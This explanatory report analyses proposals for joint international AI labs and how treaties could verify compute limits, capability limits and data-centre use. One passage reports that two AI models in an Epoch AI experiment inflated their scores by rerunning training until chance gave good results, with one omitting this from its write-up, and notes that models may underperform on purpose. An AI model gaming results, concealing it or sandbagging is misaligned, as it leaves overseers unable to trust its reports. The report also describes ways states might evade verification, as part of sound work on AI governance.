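# Joint international AI labs: the unsolved problems of verification, legitimacy and enforcement

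## What a joint international AI lab is and who has proposed one

A joint international AI lab, or joint lab, is an organisation in which several governments fund, oversee and share the development of advanced AI. Competing private companies now do most of this work, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments build the most capable systems together instead. The appeal is partly financial, since few countries can pay for such systems alone. The larger appeal is that a single project under several governments could slow down at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it, and that no one government would control the result.

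The term "joint international AI lab" covers organisations with very different ambitions. The most modest kind pools resources. Its members contribute money, chips and researchers and share the results, while members and non-members alike stay free to build whatever they like elsewhere. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since the 1950s. When the European Commission (2025) launched InvestAI, a fund for four very large computing sites, it described the partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI", meaning only that scientists and companies of every size would share computing power.

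A safety research lab would have the narrower task of studying how to test and control advanced AI, including systems built outside the lab. The lab would have to negotiate access to those systems with their owners, and its member governments would have to agree on which findings are safe to publish. It too would leave everyone free to continue developing advanced AI.

An exclusive lab is a joint lab whose members agree that nobody else may develop AI beyond a set limit. It would also pool resources and probably do safety research, so it overlaps with the other kinds of joint lab. The prohibition sets it apart and raises most of the hard questions about joint labs.

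### Training, weights and FLOP

The proposals define the limit in FLOP, the unit engineers use to measure the total arithmetic in a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train the model, a computer starts with random weights, runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment, so training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

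A run of that size needs a large building. One H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 20,000 of them would need nearly six months. The resulting model would fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training. Any agreement about who may build frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) therefore has to provide for monitoring both the buildings where models are trained and the drives that hold their weights.

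A compute threshold is a rule that forbids training runs above a certain number of FLOP or requires permission for them. It is a proxy, because governments worry about what a model can do, and FLOP measure only the computation used to train it.

### From MAGIC to a lab for two

The Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in October 2023, is the starkest version of an exclusive lab. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would impose a global moratorium on all other advanced development, fund the consortium jointly and share the benefits among themselves. Narrow systems, built for a single kind of task, could still be developed elsewhere. The proposal leaves aside whether such a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. It remains the clearest statement of what full exclusivity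 means, but a government would learn little from it about how to start such a lab or what to do about a country that declined to sign.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, has proposed something closer to a merger, in which countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project. A merger absorbs rivals only as long as they want to join. Any government or company that stays out can keep its own programme, so the merged project becomes an exclusive lab only if its members add a rule against outside programmes.

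Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that the United States and China build a lab together. This would raise quite different problems from a lab of allied democracies, where the main worry is what China does outside it. In a US-China lab, the two countries most capable of cheating are both members. Each can see at least some of what the other is doing, but each has to trust its main military competitor with a share of the model weights.

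In October 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy on the design of a joint lab. The paper ends with its limitations and a set of open questions. This is typical of the field, where proposals for joint labs have mostly outlined institutions without yet working out how to make states comply.

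### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete proposal comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. This is a more demanding definition than many people use. The proposal, called "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

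The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important to that supply, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. China and other states could join as non-founding members, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative of the world and unjust to most of its population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control.

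The lab would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its AI. It would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, on computers divided between the United States and the other founders. The United States would hold a bare majority of the votes, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Members would give up frontier training of their own, though Forethought describes the extent of this ban in three different ways. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In a later passage, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning to automate AI research. Under the draft treaty, a member may train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the lab approves and the member accepts oversight to confirm that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The lab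 could change the threshold as techniques improve.

Inspectors could enforce the broad ban by measuring computation, but to enforce the narrow one they would have to judge what an unfinished model will be able to do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that international projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside them. Forethought leans towards the narrow ban, and a companion note in the series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. A narrow ban would leave industry more to do and give states less reason to race. The note leaves open whether it is technically possible to separate the capabilities in this way. If it isn't, a ban would have to either forbid a lot of harmless work or permit some of the dangerous kind.

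A country that never joins can still be in good standing under the scheme if it has "verifiably" not tried to train above the threshold without permission and has not attacked members. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the lab's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that is not in good standing loses all of this, and members cut it out of AI-related trade. MAGIC has no such middle status, since its benefits go to signatories. Adding one is a considerable improvement because it gives outsiders something to lose, although they are still subject to a rule they did not make.

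Forethought wants a monopoly mainly because it would give the developer time. If AI systems begin to improve AI research, capability could rise very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"). A developer without close rivals could pause for a few months to check its work, which would be too risky with a rival close behind. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses and guard the weights more easily. Forethought would accept either a legal monopoly or a de facto one. A lab could get far ahead without a ban by outspending everyone, but the lead would cost more every year. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project, let alone ten trillion. A ban is cheaper but requires others to comply. The draft treaty relies on both spending and a ban.

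Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to the likely alternatives, though it considers the case mixed. A project run by the United States alone would be quicker and less bureaucratic, and might keep its secrets better because it would have fewer participants, but nothing outside the country would check a government that controlled it. Private companies under regulation would probably innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would continue to race. A global project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, but it would be harder to set up and could be deadlocked in the Security Council.

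Other countries would have to persuade the United States to share advanced AI that it might otherwise have to itself. Forethought lists both inducements, including shared costs, foreign talent and priority access to chips, and threats. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. Forethought concedes that many such threats look far-fetched today. They become more believable if leaders are convinced that an intelligence explosion is close, because a country left out might then expect to lose all influence over its future. The plan therefore has its best chance in that situation, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very big but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet.

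Forethought calls the note work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not currently plan to continue the research. The draft is valuable because it is specific enough to test, with a number, a list of members and a penalty.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 in Paris, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint lab that imposes no prohibitions. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The lab is non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*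 puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. The two figures are consistent if public money makes up the difference. According to Telecompaper, the lab is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

How much computing the lab will have is less certain. The figure in circulation is 100 million GPU-hours a year, a GPU being the type of chip on which AI runs and a GPU-hour being one such chip working for one hour. It appears in Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another outlet's article and that no human read before publication. If the figure is right, the sum is short:

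100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. A year of this computing would be enough for one run like the trillion-weight example above, with a little left over for the lab's other work. It would be a seventh of Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP for a single run, so EFAI would have to devote all its computing to one run for seven years to reach the level at which Forethought's exclusive lab would require permission. Newer chips performing 10^15 useful operations a second would raise the annual total to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

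EFAI's budget of a billion euros is roughly a thousandth of what Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by 2030. At that scale, the lab could hardly match the leading companies' training runs and would not threaten anyone's monopoly. It may well still do good research. According to Le Fil IA, its subject is untried designs, such as models of the physical world, and new designs do not always need the largest computers.

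That could change if EFAI's members gave their lab the use of one of the gigafactories that the European Commission announced under InvestAI. Each is to have around 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days at the speed assumed here. If Forethought's treaty were in force, Germany and the Netherlands, which are on Forethought's list of founders, would have promised to allow no such run without the exclusive lab's approval. France, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland, unless they had joined, would have made no such promise but would still have to ask permission or lose their good standing. The European lab would have become a breakaway programme (a rival frontier programme outside the exclusive lab) because it had grown, even if its research and its reasons for doing it had not changed.

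### Where diplomacy stands

An exclusive lab could not work for long if either Washington or Beijing opposed it, so relations between the two limit what is possible. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The agreement is more modest than its name suggests. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the White House uses it for AI of any kind, as Donald Trump prefers. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nevertheless refers to an "AI Dialogue". The two governments'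 statements otherwise match. Both governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither undertakes to limit anything.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. The meeting's trade terms were more specific and included tariff reductions on roughly $60 billion.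 Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The two governments have a forum and an agreed channel for emergencies, but they have no binding agreement on frontier AI, and nothing they have announced amounts to a joint lab. Shared testing methods would be useful, because a limit on capability only works if both sides measure capability in the same way. The emergency channel is useful too, because a government that receives an alert can ask questions before it assumes the worst. An exclusive lab would require each government to accept a limit on its own development, and they have not yet agreed what that limit would apply to.

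### What the claim to exclusivity adds

The simplest way to see the drawbacks of a monopoly is to imagine EFAI's founding agreement with one added clause that bars anyone else from training a model above 10^27 FLOP.

Without the clause, Finland only needs to know whether its partners have delivered the computing time and money they promised, which the lab's own accounts will show. The clause means it must also know whether any capable state is doing what the clause rules out, including in buildings that nobody has told Finland about. This is the problem of verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one state judge whether another is keeping its promise. Forethought covers this whole problem with the word "verifiably".

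An exclusive lab's clause also applies to countries that never agreed to it, such as India and Brazil, whereas a pooling lab makes rules only for its members, who signed up and can leave. Under Forethought's draft, the lab itself votes on whether a non-member is in good standing. Legitimacy can mean either that the lab has the right to make rules for non-members or that those countries believe it does. Their view affects how well the lab works, because governments that see the rule as a cartel's attempt to protect its lead will have few scruples about evading it.

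An exclusive lab needs enforcement, meaning some way to prevent, stop or punish a breach. If Poland left EFAI, the other six members could carry on with less computing time and fewer researchers. A member that leaves an exclusive lab and starts training on its own harms all the states that kept their word, because they closed their own programmes on the understanding that everyone else would do the same. The better they have complied, the further ahead the defector can get. Enforcement options range from withholding benefits to military force.

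The lab's designers cannot solve verification, legitimacy and enforcement one at a time. A penalty needs evidence that third countries will believe. Inspectors can gather that evidence only if a state admits them, and a state has little reason to admit inspectors from a body whose authority it rejects.

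## What members would promise, and whether the promise can be checked

States can check one another's promises only if the promises refer to something an outsider can observe. A pledge not to build dangerous AI doesn't, because two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. The founders of an exclusive lab could make their promises more precise in three ways. They could limit computation by capping the FLOP in a training run. They could limit capabilities by forbidding models that can do particular things, such as carry out AI research. Or they could limit purposes by forbidding anyone from deliberately training a model to do those things.

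Forethought's draft treaty would allow members to train an AI model with more than 10^27 FLOP of computation only if the lab approves the run and inspectors can check that the finished model will not be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The second condition limits a model's capability, whereas Forethought's other wording, a ban on training "for AI R&D", limits the purpose of training. If a company trained a model to write accounting software and later found that it could also run machine-learning experiments, the company would have breached the capability limit but not the purpose limit.

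Neither wording applies below 10^27 FLOP, so the draft would allow a member to spend 9 × 10^26 FLOP on a model built specifically to automate AI research. What the draft prohibits therefore depends mostly on the compute threshold. The threshold is practical because inspectors can estimate computation without seeing the model. They can calculate a ceiling from the number of chips in a building, their speed and the hours they run, and a run of 10^27 FLOP lasts long enough for somebody to stop it. A capability test requires access to the model, and by the time a model can show a forbidden capability, somebody can copy its weights. To check a model's purpose, inspectors would have to infer it from training data, internal instructions and training tasks.

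### Four hard cases

Developers commonly improve a model after its main training run by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This stage can add a lot of capability for little computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model.

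Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP on the main training run and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is under the threshold, but if the tenfold gain carried over, the model would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^27. Forethought's draft does not specify whether the later stage counts. It should, but the compute limit would permit this model either way. A capability limit would cover the model, provided someone repeated the test after every update. It would be unclear whether a purpose limit covered it, because training on programming problems makes a model more useful to both banks and AI labs.

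A limit on computation is even harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation. At that ratio, a developer could nearly match a model from a 10^27 FLOP run with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers usually count only the student's computation. If inspectors added the teacher's, any small model that had learned from a frontier model's text would be over the threshold, and most such models are harmless. Forethought's proposal also promises model access to countries in good standing, which would let developers there collect the outputs they need. Distillation alone does not take a student past its teacher, so it helps a country catch up with the lab more than overtake it.

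A developer could also split a run to stay under the compute limit. It could stop at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and begin a "new" run from the saved weights, but a rule that a model inherits the compute count of the weights it started from would deal with that. A subtler method is to train ten specialist models separately, each below the limit, and build a system that passes each question to the right one. Forethought defines AGI as a system "or collection of systems", but its training rule applies to individual models, so the ten specialists could together be the AGI that the treaty exists to control while each complied with the rule.

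*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a partial remedy. Its treaty would halt frontier development everywhere instead of moving it into a joint lab. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's figure, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Anyone splitting a forbidden run into unmonitored pieces would need more than a hundred of them. Forethought's plan could likewise require monitoring from 10^25, but this would mean supervising many ordinary models.

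A large scientific model poses the opposite problem. Suppose Brazil uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a climate model that cannot write a sentence. A limit on computation alone would forbid it for no good reason. Under Forethought's draft, Brazil could apply for permission, and oversight should be easy, but the project would then need approval from a lab that Brazil may not belong to. A limit on capabilities or purposes would allow the model, but inspectors would still have to check the training data, because a model trained on all the scientific literature is a general language model even if it is labeled a scientific one.

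### How a fixed threshold erodes

Even if members settled all four cases, the number would go out of date. Suppose that a run of C FLOP reaches some level of capability today, and that each year better methods divide the computation needed for that level by g. After t years, the matching run needs

C × g^(-t) FLOP.

If the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of g each year, then with g = 3, a model trained with C = 10^27 operations could be matched with 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. Three is a common estimate of g, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The best current guess, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, is around 10 when all training is counted, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% chance that g lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress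 Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate.

| Yearly gain g | Matching run after one year | After two years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 12 months |
| 3 (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 7.6 months |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 3.6 months |
| 50 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 months |
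| 60 (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2 months |

If the true figure is 2, members could revisit the threshold every few years. If it is 50, they would have to divide the threshold by more than 2,000 within two years to keep blocking equally capable models, and by then a training run for such a model would be small enough to be legal even under MIRI's treaty.

The range is so wide because researchers have little data. They usually pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computation at different dates, and fit a line. Few companies publish their training computation, so some lines are fitted to only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would make g equal to 5^12, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*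 (2025) obtained estimates from 2 to 400 by this method, with a median of around 10, and calls the method quite unreliable. Estimates from statistical models are also uncertain. One model assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI accepts that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

There may be no single value of g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from replacing an older network design with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements behave like this, anyone confined to small runs benefits less from them, so a treaty that stops large runs would also slow the erosion of its own threshold, which would help an exclusive lab. But the experiments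 stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of Forethought's threshold, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently rose for about a year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Distillation makes the figures even harder to interpret. When the data include a student model but not its teacher's computation, g overstates how much methods have improved. It may still be the right figure for a country that can buy access to a strong teacher. A country without that access would progress more slowly, so the right threshold depends partly on how freely the lab shares its models.

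AI could also raise g. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, points out that better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the yearly gain would be squared, so a tenfold gain would become a hundredfold gain.

### What a capability test can show

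A limit on capabilities does not erode in this way, because a model that can automate AI research exceeds the limit however little it cost to train. But members would need a test for that ability, and the results of the best recent attempt leave much uncertain.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked models to invent a training method. The benchmark was a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to beat a strong existing baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. Its method slowed training, however, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared equal training times and excluded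 gains obtained outside the rules. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Researchers had to check every result by hand, and treaty inspectors would have to do the same.

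Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its test, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, which suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out. A test of originality stops working once its answer is in the training data, so inspectors would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

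A high score on such a test would be strong evidence that a model had the forbidden ability, but a low score would show only that the model failed at one problem with one set of tools and one budget. A model may also underperform deliberately or because its developer trained it to. The draft treaty sets no score at which automation becomes "meaningful", so governments could argue in good faith about whether 15% qualifies.

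At the H100 speed used earlier, the 3,000 GPU-hour budget comes to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of Forethought's threshold. A limit on large runs would not cover experiments this small, so researchers can use them to look for better training methods. If they find some, developers could train more capable models below the threshold, and the limit would become less effective even if every member complied.

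A model that cannot do research alone may still make human researchers much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

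Those figures are very close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This is far more precise than "meaningfully automate", yet people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads the evidence as showing that it already has. The estimated speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 can't settle the disagreement, because that range includes values both below and above two.

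For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had Anthropic's cooperation and extensive private data. The report records that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A rival state's inspectors would probably see less. They would also have to persuade governments that had not seen the redacted parts.

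In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest survey of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing is becoming harder as models improve. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models do very well on programming tasks that a computer can mark. A treaty test made up of such programming tasks would therefore overstate how much of AI research a model can take over. Testing models on tasks that require judgment would need human markers whom both sides trust.

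To fix some of the difficulty more simply, inspectors should record the underlying quantity a test measures, such as how fast a model's programs run. Many tests record only a pass or a fail, and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that models with equal pass rates could differ more than tenfold in the underlying quantity.

### Limits on purposes and on research

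A promise to train AI only for certain purposes is the weakest kind rivals can make, because the same training serves permitted and forbidden ends. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol as a general product and has also used it to carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna. Sol did this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. An inspector who read every instruction in Sol's own training might have found only programming practice and no sign that Sol would be used to train another model.

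A promise about specific activities would be easier to check than one about purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the American government's database of occupations, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Members could promise to report when any task passed a certain rating, or to keep AI out of particular tasks. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, so for now governments could use the list to decide what to measure, but they would still need actual measurements.

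Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into better algorithms, along with any research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This would slow the erosion itself, since g falls if nobody is looking for improvements. But inspectors would have to police small experiments and ideas, whereas a limit on computation only requires them to watch large buildings. Forethought's draft has no such restriction. An exclusive lab that wanted one would have to forbid outsiders from doing the same research it was doing, and they would resent that more than a halt that applied to everyone.

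### Who changes the number

Both treaties make their thresholds adjustable, which seems necessary because a fixed threshold would soon permit what the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, so negotiators should start with a low threshold and revise it.

The objection is that whoever adjusts the threshold decides what everyone else may build. On the reported figures, the European Future AI Initiative would need seven years of computing to reach Forethought's threshold. If the exclusive lab divided the threshold by 10 after a year to keep up with better algorithms, a single year-long run in Europe would require permission, even though the Europeans had bought no new chips. To them, a justified correction would look the same as an attempt to close down a competitor, particularly as Forethought leaves the threshold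 "up to Intelsat for AGI" and omits it from the list of major decisions that need a two-thirds vote.

Tying the threshold to the measured value of g instead would only move the power to whoever measures g, because after two years the two ends of Epoch AI's range give thresholds that differ by a factor of 625. A better compromise would be a default schedule that members fix in advance and could depart from only by a large majority. Suppose they agreed to divide the threshold by 3 each year. If g is really 10, after two years the threshold would be 11 times too high to stop the matching run. If g is really 2, it would be a little over twice as strict as necessary. Governments could plan around errors of that size, and outsiders would know what they were accepting when they chose to remain in good standing.

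### Measurements that would decide between the promises

The most useful number would be g at the scale a treaty would cover. Researchers could train models with old and new methods at several sizes, well above the 10^18 FLOP at which existing experiments stop, and include data quality and reinforcement learning, which earlier work mostly left out. They should run each comparison with and without a stronger teacher to find out how much of the apparent progress comes from distillation. Companies may already have some of this data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks they probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish the results. A limit on computation would be workable with annual revision if g is near 3, but could gain only a year or two if g is near 50.

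Governments considering a capability limit still lack evidence on whether test scores predict real acceleration. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its experiment, and it could give the same problem and the same 3,000 GPU-hours to human researchers, with and without AI assistance. If companies that use the models also reported how much faster they were working, governments could see which score corresponds to a doubling of the pace. They could then write that score into a treaty in place of "meaningfully".

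Negotiators should run a blind trial before they limit the purposes for which members may train AI models. Developers would train several models, some for AI research and some for commercial programming, and give the complete training records to inspectors who did not know which was which. If the inspectors could not sort the models much better than chance, negotiators should leave purposes out of the treaty.

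## Checking data centres that states declare

With a compute threshold, inspectors do not have to judge what a model is for, but they still have to find out how a data centre's chips have been used. An exclusive lab would not remove this problem, because its members would keep large data centres at home to run AI models for customers, and the same chips could train a forbidden model.

Suppose that China has joined an exclusive lab with Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP and has declared a data centre, meaning that it has reported the site and opened it to checks. The site has 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. China says that the chips do only inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. American inspectors want to know whether the site is also training a frontier model. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days there, as it would at a European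 gigafactory, so the inspectors would have months to notice it. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a training run at the site would reach in seven hours.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inspectors' work at a declared data centre into three tasks. They must confirm that the chips did the work the operator declared, that this work obeys the rules, and that the chips did no other large-scale work. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features built into the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could do the whole job alone, so the others serve as backups. Within a layer, though, a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest method,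 so the layer is only about as strong as that method.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in these checks, but they list research that would have to succeed first. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers. The layers that rely on people could start sooner.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI discuss much the same material in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and estimate how long each method would take to develop. Their November 2024 estimates are based on the assumptions that governments badly want the agreement to work and that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to get around it.

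| Method | What it relies on | What it could expose | Feasibility and development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, guarding exits | Inspectors can enter the site | Its size and layout | High; under 2 years |
| Seals that show tampering | Nobody can open and reseal a server unnoticed | Almost nothing | High; 1–5 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Both sides trust the processor and its casing | Potentially everything the chip does | Medium; 2–5 years |
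| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Large training runs need fast links | Wiring and traffic volumes | High; under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | Complete records and a computer both sides trust | Weights, code and data, if that computer leaks | Medium; 1–5 years |
| Comparing power use with a recorded pattern | An honest recording of permitted work | Code, while inspectors make the recording | High; under 2 years |

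### Counting chips and sealing servers

The inspectors would begin with a register that lists every chip by its identity number. On site, they would pick chips at random and check that each was in its registered location. An accurate count would let them calculate the most computing the site could do. At the training speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Inspectors under the START nuclear arms treaty watched the gates of missile factories for the same reason. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a server, but could not prevent it.

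These methods need little new technology and reveal few secrets, but a row of servers looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training one. If inspectors have no better method, they can ask the operator to switch the chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this wherever other checks gave too little assurance, and inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off. This check is very reliable but very disruptive, because companies and public services may depend on the models the site runs.

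Counting chips is also of little use unless it covers most of the world's chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about every check on declared chips. Even a perfect inspection of one site would not reassure anyone who suspected that China had a second, undeclared one.

### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already have features that could help inspectors. With "secure boot", a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version. "Confidential Computing" lets two parties feed encrypted data to a chip so that only a program they have both approved can use it. Chips with both features could sign a certificate for every piece of work, recording which code and data produced the result. Inspectors would read the certificates without seeing the weights. Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent of the layers, because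 with every other method inspectors have to infer from the outside what a chip is doing.

But both governments would have to trust the chip. If the Chinese site used Nvidia chips, Beijing might suspect the American designer of leaving a back door. If it used Huawei chips, Washington might suspect them of producing false certificates. Such security features have been broken even without a government trying. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security chip that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's products of this type. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

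The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests without either side exposing its material. The parties all wanted the pilot to work, but an inspector in China would need the technology to stay secure against a government that controlled the building.

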